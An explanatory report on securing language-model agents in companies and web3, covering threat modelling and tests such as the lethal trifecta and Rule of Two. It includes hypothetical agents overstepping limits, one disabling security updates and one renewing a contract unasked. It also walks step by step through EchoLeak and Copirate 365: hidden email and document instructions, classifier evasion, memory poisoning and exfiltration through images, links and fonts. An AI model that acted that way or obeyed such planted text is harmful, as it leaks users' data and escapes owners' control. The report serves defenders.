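# Securing language models in enterprise and web3 operations

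## What changes when a language model is connected to a business

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Companies first used these models to draft, summarise and answer questions, and a person reviewed the output before it could affect anything. Many companies have since connected models to mailboxes, customer databases, code repositories and payment systems. Some organisations in web3, the industry built on blockchains, have connected models to wallets that hold money. Engineers call a model an agent when it runs in a loop with tools that let it take actions as well as write text.

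Securing this kind of deployment means limiting the damage when the model makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it. The damage can go beyond the bad text a chatbot might produce, because an agent can leak a file, delete a table or send a payment to the wrong person.

### One stream of text

A model's input is a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The surrounding software builds that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, and any documents the task needs. The model then predicts what should come next, one token at a time.

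Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed. An attacker would type a database command into a web form, and the database would run it. Developers now send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text can never run as a command. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. The article concludes that a complete fix may never come.

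Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that the model follows as an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types it into the system. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, publicised an early example by Riley Goodside, in which a model was asked to translate a sentence but instead followed the sentence's instruction to output a joke phrase. In the indirect form, the text arrives in content that the model reads while working for somebody else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced this idea and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot, among other systems. The attacker does not need direct access to the victim's system and only has to leave text where the model is likely to read it, such as on a web page or in an email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's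 screening model to approve the candidate.

Developers label the parts of the input with special markers that show whether text came from the developer, the user or a tool, and training teaches the model to give each source a different level of authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how these labels affect the model's internal activity. They wrapped identical web passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise from that activity which label surrounded a passage. Then they took a conversation about gardening and labelled all of it as user text, including passages that the model had written as private reasoning. The style of those passages outweighed their label, and the classifier gave them an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning and 2% of being the user's words.

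This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

In another of the paper's experiments, a plainly worded injection hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against all but one model, while hostile text that imitated a more trusted source succeeded 56% to 70% of the time. Ye and colleagues infer that models have memorised familiar attacks without learning to track who is speaking. Better training can lower these rates, but a defender cannot treat a low rate as a security boundary, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack.

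### From text to action

A model can only produce text, so other software must carry out any action. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes the sequence. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each accepts. When a task needs a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request such as "query the customer table for this account number". The developer's code runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then make further calls before it gives a final answer.

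A connector is the software and credentials that let a model read or change data in another system. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

The connector gives the model its authority to act. If an agent sends an email, the mail server receives a valid request from a valid account, whether the instruction came from the employee or from a line in a stranger's attachment. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and suggests estimating the risk by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

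The loop also puts tool results into the same stream as the instructions, so injected text can enter through any tool that fetches outside content.

A company's control over a tool call also depends on where the tool runs. For most tools, the company's own code carries out the request and can refuse it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, usually before any response reaches the company. The company can control those calls only through settings or by not using the tool.

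### Four kinds of deployment

The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, from the security vendor Intrinsec, sorts company systems into four kinds. The division is useful because the customer controls different things in each.

The most familiar kind is **an assistant inside purchased software**, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendor hosts the model, while the customer decides who may use it and which data it can reach. Staff use these assistants to summarise long email threads, prepare for meetings or find old contracts.

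**An internal chatbot with retrieval** is a chatbot that the company runs itself and that answers from the company's own documents. Retrieval means searching those documents and placing the results in the model's input. For example, when an employee asks how much parental leave she can take, the software finds the relevant passages of the staff handbook and the model writes an answer from them. IT help desks and technical support teams use the same design. Anyone who can edit an indexed document can add text to the model's input.

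**An agent with tools** can change things. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, which reports on research by the vendor Cisco, describes company assistants that query internal databases, book services and open pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, works through hypothetical failures of a customer support agent that sorts tickets and looks up accounts, and of a procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers.

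**An in-house model pipeline** is the set of systems a company uses to train or adapt its own model. An insurer might adapt an open model to sort claims, or a manufacturer might adapt one to classify fault reports. The company then needs to protect the training data, the tests and the store of finished models, because someone who alters them can change how the model behaves before anyone uses it.

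Real systems often fit more than one of these categories. Intrinsec notes that a purchased assistant can also have tools, so a software update may turn a product that a company bought as a search aid into an agent. What a system can read and do is a better guide to its risk than the label it was sold under.

### Web3 and its uses for models

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep and update under shared rules, with no bank in charge. The network accepts a transaction if it carries a valid signature. That signature is made with a private key, a secret number that authorises transactions from a particular address. Whoever holds the key controls the funds at that address. A wallet is the software or device that stores the key and signs with it.

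Some blockchains also store programs called smart contracts, which hold assets and run as written. Decentralised finance (DeFi) uses smart contracts to do the work of exchanges and lenders. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote on proposals in proportion to the tokens they hold, and smart contracts often carry out the result, including payments from a shared treasury.

These organisations use models for much the same office work as anyone else, including answering support questions and writing and reviewing code, though the code may be a smart contract that will hold other people's money. They also have uses of their own. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a review of 317 works, covers trading, portfolio management, treasury operations and governance. It classifies the ways of connecting an agent to a chain by how much the agent may do. An agent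 that summarises governance proposals for DAO members only needs read access. A treasury assistant can prepare a transaction for people to sign. A trading agent may sign transactions itself, with or without limits.

The danger rises sharply when a model can sign blockchain transactions. Algithami contrasts these with ordinary requests to a web service. A mistaken web request usually returns wrong information, and an administrator can revoke the credential behind it. But a settled transaction is final, and anyone who has the private key can spend the funds it controls. On many chains, anyone can also see pending transactions, and traders profit by placing their own around them. An agent can therefore lose money even on a trade its owner intended.

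### One hostile sentence in four systems

Suppose a stranger hides a sentence in a PDF invoice, instructing whatever is processing the document to drop its task and send the most valuable thing it can access to an address the stranger controls. Suppose also that the model follows the instruction, though on many attempts it would not.

When a clerk pastes the invoice into a text-only chatbot, the model can't search files or send anything. The worst outcome is a deceptive answer, such as a summary that leaves out an inflated charge or a reply that sends the clerk to a fake login page. That can still cost money, but only if the clerk acts on the answer.

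Now the invoice sits in a shared folder that a retrieval assistant searches. An ordinary question about suppliers can bring the sentence into the model's input without anyone pasting it. The assistant can also search anything else its connector is allowed to read, including salaries or merger plans if someone set the permissions too loosely. The worst outcome is exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read. Even an assistant with no tool for sending data can leak it if the chat window automatically loads images from outside addresses, because an image's address can contain the stolen text.

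An attacker needs no such trick if the agent can read and send email. The attacker sends the invoice to the company, and the agent opens it, searches the mailbox and sends the contents to the address. At worst, the attacker gets everything in the mailbox and can also write to customers or the finance team from a genuine account. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that such an agent could forward the hostile text to its contacts, whose agents would then read it, so that the attack spreads like a computer worm.

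An agent that can freely sign transactions from a wallet could lose every asset the wallet's key controls, possibly before anyone notices. Shutting down the agent and changing every password would not recover the funds. The potential loss is much smaller if the agent only prepares transactions for a person to sign, provided that the person really checks them.

The sentence was the same each time, and the model could have been too, but the loss grew with the access the organisation had granted. For the same reason, mistakes matter even when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

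### How widely organisations use these systems

About a fifth of businesses in the United States and the European Union use AI, according to official statistics. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses used AI in the survey period ending on 3 May 2026, as did 37% of those with at least 250 employees. A related Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, in The Brussels Times, reports that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more staff used AI in 2025.

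Consultants' surveys give much higher figures. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, reports that nearly nine in ten work for organisations that use AI regularly. About a third of the respondents came from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, whereas a national sample consists mostly of small firms, so the two sets of figures need not conflict. The McKinsey survey is more useful for separating agents from chatbots. Of its respondents, 47% said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise. Among the billion-dollar companies, 40% were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier; among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. Respondents most often reported agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering.

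In the research by Cisco, which sells security products, only 29% of organisations said they were prepared to secure the agents they planned to deploy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations with autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said they let some changes reach live systems after automated checks alone, or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect who happened to answer, but more than half were still willing to let some changes go live without human review.

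Payments by agents are hard to measure. The best public evidence comes from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Keyrock counts 176 million x402 payments in a report with Coinbase, which helped create the protocol. It is unclear how many of these payments came from agents, because ordinary scripts and companies paying themselves leave the same record on the blockchain.

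Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study by the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, tried to separate agents' payments from other payments. Starting with about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million of likely commerce. Hodge then applied two tests. The permissive one counted payers as agents if their payments were small and varied in amount. The strict one also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. On these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the commerce, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million in total. Hodge puts their current spending at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The true figure could be higher, because the tests would miss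 an agent that keeps paying one service a fixed price.

The academic paper *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by tracing money between addresses. It covered 136.7 million x402 payments worth $44.1 million on Base, a blockchain, over 280 days to June 2026. In about 85% of payments, the money never left the group of linked wallets that had paid it. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name, although as much as $20.3 million could have been independent trade. They calculated that anyone could reproduce the payment count for about $356,000 in transaction fees, which makes it a poor measure of adoption.

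Some reported totals are much larger. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment of the same technical form across five blockchains in August. It found that almost all the money went through a single bridge, a service that moves assets between chains, and that agents accounted for at most tens of thousands of dollars.

All of these studies measure one payment protocol, x402. They do not cover agents that trade or manage a treasury, where a single wallet can hold more than agents spend through x402 in a year. Because the sums are small, agent payments have had little testing at scale, and a record of few incidents so far is weak evidence that they are safe.

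## Drawing up the threat model for a deployment

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation could lose through a system, who or what could cause the loss, and how. For an agent, it helps to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in a stranger's text, and then to work out what the stranger could do as a result. The team should do this before anyone issues credentials, because staff soon depend on whatever access an agent already has.

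Two invented deployments serve as examples. In the first, a manufacturer runs an accounts-payable assistant that reads the 2,000 emails its suppliers send each month, matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts payments, which a finance clerk releases. The assistant answers suppliers' routine questions by itself. It can also edit supplier records, because suppliers often change their addresses and contact names. The second deployment is a DAO's treasury agent, which manages $5 million in tokens. It trades to keep the holdings near targets that members voted for, pays contributors, and signs its own transactions.

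### Assets, inputs and powers

The team first lists what the manufacturer could lose, including the money in its payment account, the secrecy of its suppliers' bank details and negotiated prices, and the accuracy of its supplier records. Teams easily overlook what the agent itself needs to run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point out that an agent gathers users' prompts, company documents and the keys to other services in one place, which makes it attractive to attackers. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper from the security consultancy NCC Group, adds the computing power behind the model, which an outsider can waste or put to other uses.

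Next the team lists every input and who can write to it. The name of a source often makes it sound safer than it is. A supplier record sits in the manufacturer's own database, but some of its text came from the supplier. The descriptions that tell a model what each tool does are also inputs, and the agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Any notes the agent keeps between tasks are inputs too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from an industry body of AI developers, points out that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after the original source has gone. A price feed also belongs on the list, because anyone with enough money to move the price of a thinly traded token can change what the treasury agent reads.

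The team then lists tools, credentials and outgoing channels. It should record everything a credential allows, even if the agent's task needs only a fraction of it. Outgoing channels are easy to miss. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that data can leave through a web request, an automatically loaded image or a link that a user clicks. A payment can also carry data in its reference field, which the recipient can read.

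OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, offers three terms for judging these powers. An agent's reachable surface is all the data, actions and destinations it can reach. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious thing it can finish before an independent decision is required.

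On that last measure, the accounts-payable assistant is more dangerous than it looks. The clerk releases each payment, but the assistant can change a supplier's bank account number on its own. If an attacker got it to substitute their account, the supplier's next genuine invoice would produce a draft payment with a familiar name and the correct amount, and the clerk would have little reason to stop it.

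### Adversaries, mistakes and ranking

An outsider needs only an email address to reach the accounts-payable assistant. Messages from known suppliers can also be malicious, since a criminal may have taken over a supplier's mailbox.

Insiders can use an agent as a confused deputy. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. When a malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, the agent does both.

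A compromised supplier attacks through something the company chose to install. If the manufacturer uses another firm's tool to read invoices, a malicious update could alter the amounts on every invoice the tool processes.

The model itself also belongs on the list. nccdavid recommends treating language models as potential threat actors and denying them any asset that designers would deny an attacker. This makes sense even if the model has no malice. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. A spending cap would not catch this error because it doesn't restrict the kinds of commitment the agent can make.

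Finally, the team traces each path from a writer, through an input and a tool, to a harm, and ranks the paths. The agencies advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is the hardest to estimate. A measured attack success rate shows how often attacks succeeded against a model in a test, but it is little help in predicting how often criminals will attack or what new attacks they will invent. It is therefore safer to rank by impact and reversibility first, and to use likelihood only to separate paths that rank closely on the other two.

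For each path near the top, OpenAI recommends identifying an independent boundary that limits the effect even when the model is wrong. The boundary might be a person, a bank's own limit, or a reference monitor, which is a component outside the model that checks each action against a policy. The finished document should also name an owner for each serious effect and state which changes, such as a new tool, will trigger another review.

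For the accounts-payable assistant, the ranking might look like this:

| Input | Who can write to it | Power it could trigger | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails and attachments | Anyone with an email address | Edit supplier records | Genuine payments go to an attacker's account |
| Supplier emails and attachments | Anyone with an email address | Reply to suppliers | A stranger receives bank details and negotiated prices |
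| Results from the invoice-reading tool | Its vendor, or someone who has compromised the vendor | Draft payments | Wrong amounts appear on many drafts at once |
| Supplier emails and attachments | Anyone with an email address | Draft payments | The clerk releases payment for a false invoice |
| Text in supplier records | Purchasing staff, and suppliers through earlier emails | All of the above | A hostile instruction takes effect weeks after it arrived |
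| No hostile input | Nobody; the model makes a mistake | Draft payments and edit records | The company pays twice, or pays the wrong supplier |

Approval by the clerk protects only some of these rows, and its value depends on the clerk's workload. If half of the 2,000 emails contain an invoice, the clerk has to judge nearly 50 drafts every working day.

No clerk stands between the treasury agent and the money, so its worst outcomes are larger and harder to reverse:

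| Input | Who can write to it | Power it could trigger | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts and governance proposals | Anyone who can join the forum | Sign transfers | The full $5 million goes to an attacker's address |
| Results from a trading plug-in | Its developer, or someone who has compromised the developer | Sign trades and transfers | A routine-looking transaction empties the wallet |
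| Token prices | Traders able to move a thin market, and the data provider | Trade | The agent buys worthless tokens at an inflated price |
| Contributors' payment requests | Contributors, or someone who has taken over their accounts | Pay contributors | Wages go to a substituted address |
| No hostile input | Nobody; the model makes a mistake | Trade and pay | A misplaced decimal point multiplies a payment by ten or more |

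### Two quick tests

Going through every path takes days. For teams that want an answer in a minute, Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for the risk of data theft. An agent is exposed if it can access private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The accounts-payable assistant meets all three conditions because it can access suppliers' bank details, reads strangers' emails, and sends replies.

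The test doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists attack. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of hole, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Almost all the vendors fixed the holes promptly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. But a company that connects tools from different makers can create the combination itself, and no single vendor can then repair it. Sometimes one connector is enough to create it, as with GitHub's MCP connector, which could read public issues that anyone may file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

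The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft. A DAO's holdings are usually visible to everyone on the blockchain, so the treasury agent might have no private data. The agent would then pass the test, but an attacker could still take the $5 million. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledged this gap and welcomed a broader test from Meta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts a rule that developers of the Chromium browser have used since 2019. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the original: code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version limits an agent, within one session, to two of these properties:

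- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a record or a bank balance. An agent that needs all three properties should not run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs human approval or another reliable check.

The treasury agent fails this test because its wallet is a sensitive system and its trades change state. To satisfy the rule, the email assistant in Meta's example could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The accounts-payable assistant needs strangers' emails and supplier data to do its job, so the practical choice is to restrict what it can send and change. An agent may also switch between permitted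 combinations during a session. Meta describes one that browses the web without private data, then permanently loses its outgoing channels before it opens internal systems.

Meta's diagram had labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state "safe", but Willison objected that it can cause harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without it could change only things that don't matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply resolves the objection only if the team is honest about what is sensitive. For example, a team could easily classify the company's public support account as harmless, even though the agent could post a fraudster's payment details there.

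Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. One of its examples, a coding agent that can access and change live systems, satisfies the rule because it reads only filtered data, but it could still delete a database by accident. Memory creates another gap, since an agent may carry notes from a hostile email into a new session. The rule also doesn't account for the amount at stake, so it treats a wallet holding $50 the same as one holding $5 million.

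The rule's fallback, human approval, may be weaker than it sounds. Willison reports on a controlled study of 1,053 paid developers in which human review stopped an unwanted action 13.6% of the time, against 89% for an automatic check. Even the automatic check would have let through about one in nine unwanted actions. The developers were approving code commands, and a clerk who can compare a payment with a purchase order may do better. Still, the result is a strong reason not to count human approval as a dependable boundary until someone has tested it.

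Both tests are most useful for rejecting bad designs early. An agent that fails either one needs to be changed or closely supervised, but an agent that passes both still needs to go through the full procedure.

### Official caution and the case for wider use

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. All six agencies come from the Five Eyes countries, which share intelligence. They sort the risks into five categories:

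- **Privilege** risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration** risks include checking permissions once at start-up and relying on that answer from then on.
- **Behaviour** risks cover misunderstood goals, harmful shortcuts, deception, and manipulation by attackers.
- **Structural** risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one component's error can spread to the rest.
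- **Accountability** risks arise when nobody can reconstruct which component made a decision, or why.

When tracing paths to harm, a team is most likely to miss the accountability category. Poor records delay the discovery of the first loss and make the next one more likely, even though they don't cause the first.

The agencies' procurement example shows how these problems combine. To reduce friction, an organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted account. The scenario is hypothetical, but the organisation's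 decisions in it are ordinary administrative ones, and the manufacturer could make the same ones with its accounts-payable assistant.

The agencies want organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, begin with limited access and expand it in stages. They also suggest asking whether a simpler tool would do, or whether a repetitive process needs to exist. They want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and testing methods mature.

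Taken literally, the advice about low-risk tasks would rule out both invented deployments, because bank details are sensitive and unsupervised control of $5 million is not low risk. But the same document recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. Those controls would have little purpose if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks, so the agencies evidently expect some to go further.

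AI developers argue that organisations can safely let agents act with some autonomy. OpenAI calls its aim "governed agent autonomy". It describes a company giving an agent authority for one task at a time, enforcing the limits outside the model, and requiring separate approval for new commitments. Routine invoices can then go through without a person handling each one. The Frontier Model Forum says tighter limits can make agents less useful, as when an agent that updates a calendar from an inbox every day must ask for permission each time. The Forum also argues that skilled and risk-tolerant users may reasonably give agents more sensitive work.

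These organisations have a commercial interest in wider use, but the argument about design is sound, if incomplete. Risk depends on what an agent can complete, and a company can limit that without banning a whole category of work. Showing that the limits hold is difficult. The agencies say that current evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. A sensible default is to follow the agencies' advice and make exceptions one path at a time, where a boundary outside the model caps the loss at an amount the organisation could bear. The manufacturer could meet that standard by removing the assistant's power to edit bank details and send unreviewed replies. The DAO could have the agent prepare transactions for people to sign, or give it a much smaller wallet.

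### Shared lists and collected cases

A team working alone will miss threats, and the agencies recommend checking a threat model against published catalogues. OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its lists of common web security flaws, released a catalogue for AI agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, and its expert reviewers included people from the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

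*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks. Several match paths that the procedure would already have found: an attacker redirects the agent's goal, the agent misuses a legitimate tool, someone abuses the agent's identity or privileges, or a supplier's component becomes malicious. The list also includes unexpected code execution, poisoning of an agent's memory, and "rogue agents", which act against their owners' wishes without an attacker.

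The remaining three risks are the most likely to be missing from a first draft. Agents may accept forged messages from one another. A false signal may cascade through automated systems, as when the treasury agent sells on a bad price and a second agent treats the sale as news. A confident, well-written explanation may persuade a person to approve something harmful, especially a clerk who reads the assistant's summary instead of the invoice. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example incident for all ten risks except these three and identity abuse. The list is useful for prompting discussion but should not be used as a ranking.

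MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS. The July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (2026) groups attackers' methods under 16 tactics, or aims an attacker pursues along the way, such as gaining initial access, stealing credentials or exfiltrating data. These tactics help a team break an attack path into steps and look for a place to interrupt it. According to the entry on lateral movement, for instance, agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

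ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting. The higher grades are "demonstrated" and then "realized", which means the technique has been used in real attacks. A team can use these grades to compare two attack paths that threaten similar harm.

The Five Eyes agencies caution that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models may not fully capture threats unique to agents. MITRE has been filling that gap. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. But ATLAS catalogues adversaries' methods, so a team still has to add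 the model's own mistakes to its threat model.

For a sense of what has already happened, Intrinsec collected 36 public cases, of which 20 were real incidents and 16 were research:

| Type of case | Research | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain or platform compromise | 2 | 4 |
| Abuse of an agent's tools | 3 | 3 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 3 | 2 |
| Excessive permissions for assistants or connectors | 2 | 2 |
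| Theft or exhaustion of computing resources | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary software flaws around the model | 1 | 2 |
| Leaks through logs and transcripts | 0 | 2 |
| Leaks of the developer's instructions | 1 | 1 |
| Poisoning of searchable documents | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a model by querying it | 0 | 1 |
| Direct prompt injection | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Intrinsec lists five cases of unsafe output handling, but four appear to be cross-references to cases that it counts elsewhere.

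The vendor, Intrinsec, infers that supply chains and tool abuse, with six cases each, are the most important current risks. The counts are weak evidence for this ranking because Intrinsec chose the cases for being notable, indirect prompt injection has only one fewer, and the cases differ enormously in size. For example, a single case covers 31 companies that Microsoft found had put hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember those companies as trusted sources or recommend them first.

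The collection is better evidence of variety. Intrinsec also observes that many losses begin with phishing or a stolen account and grow because an AI feature has access to too much. For example, someone could steal the clerk's password, log in, and ask the accounts-payable assistant for every supplier's bank details. Neither quick test would reveal this path.

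## Instructions hidden in emails, documents and tool results

An attacker who has the clerk's password can ask the accounts-payable assistant for data directly. Without the password, the attacker needs a way to get text into the model's input and a way to get the answer back out.

### Ways in and ways out

A stranger's text can reach an assistant through emails, shared documents, web pages and tool results. Some attackers use links instead. Most major assistants accept links that contain a question, and clicking one opens the assistant with the question already filled in. The assistant then treats the attacker's text as the user's own request.

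Attackers have mostly relied on the chat window to get data out. Assistants write answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the window displays as a formatted page. If an answer includes an image, the browser requests it from whatever address the answer gives, and the server's owner can read any data in that address, as in the invoice example. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of several attacks on Microsoft's assistants, traces the method to Bing's chatbot in 2023 and ranks it among the most common security flaws in AI applications.

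Links leak data in the same way, but someone has to click them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon stopped displaying links in its business assistant, Amazon Q, to deal with a similar problem.

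Sometimes stolen data never crosses the company's own network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them. The request came from the provider's servers, so the company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.

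### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak shows that one email can get past multiple safeguards. Aim Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, built the attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Copilot can search an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, so its search can return a stranger's email alongside the company's own documents. Ravia (2025) describes each step of the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

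Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, to look for prompt injection before anything reached Copilot. Aim got its email past the classifier by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email, which required the employee to ask a question that matched it. The employee didn't need to open the email. Many retrieval systems cut documents into passages, convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and select the passages closest to the question. A short email would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one, divided into supposed guides to onboarding, leave of absence and other staff matters, and repeated the instructions in each part. Ravia did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but in testing, questions on various topics retrieved the email.

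At that point the model had the employee's question, internal documents and the stranger's email in one stream of text. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information and write it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to data that the text's author has no right to see. Anything in the model's input could leak, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched.

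Getting the data out took the most work. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but only if they were written in the usual Markdown form. It missed links that had their label in one place and their address further down. It also missed images written this way, and images load without a click.

The last obstacle was the content security policy on Microsoft's page, which lists the only sites from which the browser may load each kind of content. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams address would fetch any other address given to it. The browser requested the image through Teams, which sent the stolen text to the attacker. The email had also told Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

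Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, so its claim that EchoLeak was the first of its kind should be treated with caution. Willison, in a blog post, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. The more important advance was that EchoLeak worked without the victim pointing the assistant at the hostile text, which most earlier demonstrations required.

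Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content, but it cites no source for this. If this is correct, Microsoft closed the route by which data left, but the model could still follow a stranger's instructions. According to Ravia, no setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the attack, so companies that buy an assistant depend heavily on how its vendor displays answers.

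### Copirate 365 and planted memories

An EchoLeak email could do harm only when a search retrieved it. The researcher behind Embrace The Red found a way to make an attack on Copilot last longer, as part of a set of flaws called Copirate 365. The attack used Copilot's memory, which saves facts about a user and adds them to later conversations. Microsoft had turned memory on by default, and Copilot could save a memory without the user's confirmation. In one demonstration, a document made Copilot record that its user preferred Mandarin, and Copilot then answered English questions in Mandarin.

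A more harmful version hid instructions in a biography of Albert Einstein. When the user uploaded the document and asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one that ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. The hidden instructions were to save a memory when the user replied, whether the answer was yes or no. Embrace The Red reports that delaying an action in this way often gets it past a product's safeguards.

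The saved memory contained an instruction for Copilot to display any password or code in a small web page inside the chat. Copilot removed ordinary images from such pages but still loaded fonts, and it restricted font sources less strictly than image sources. The page requested a font from the researcher's server and included the password in the address. From then on, a password pasted into any new conversation would leak, even if the user never opened the biography again.

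Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that attackers without access to memory have to succeed in a single prompt, while those with access can stage an attack over time. The delay also makes the attack harder to investigate, because the harm occurs long after the model reads the text that caused it.

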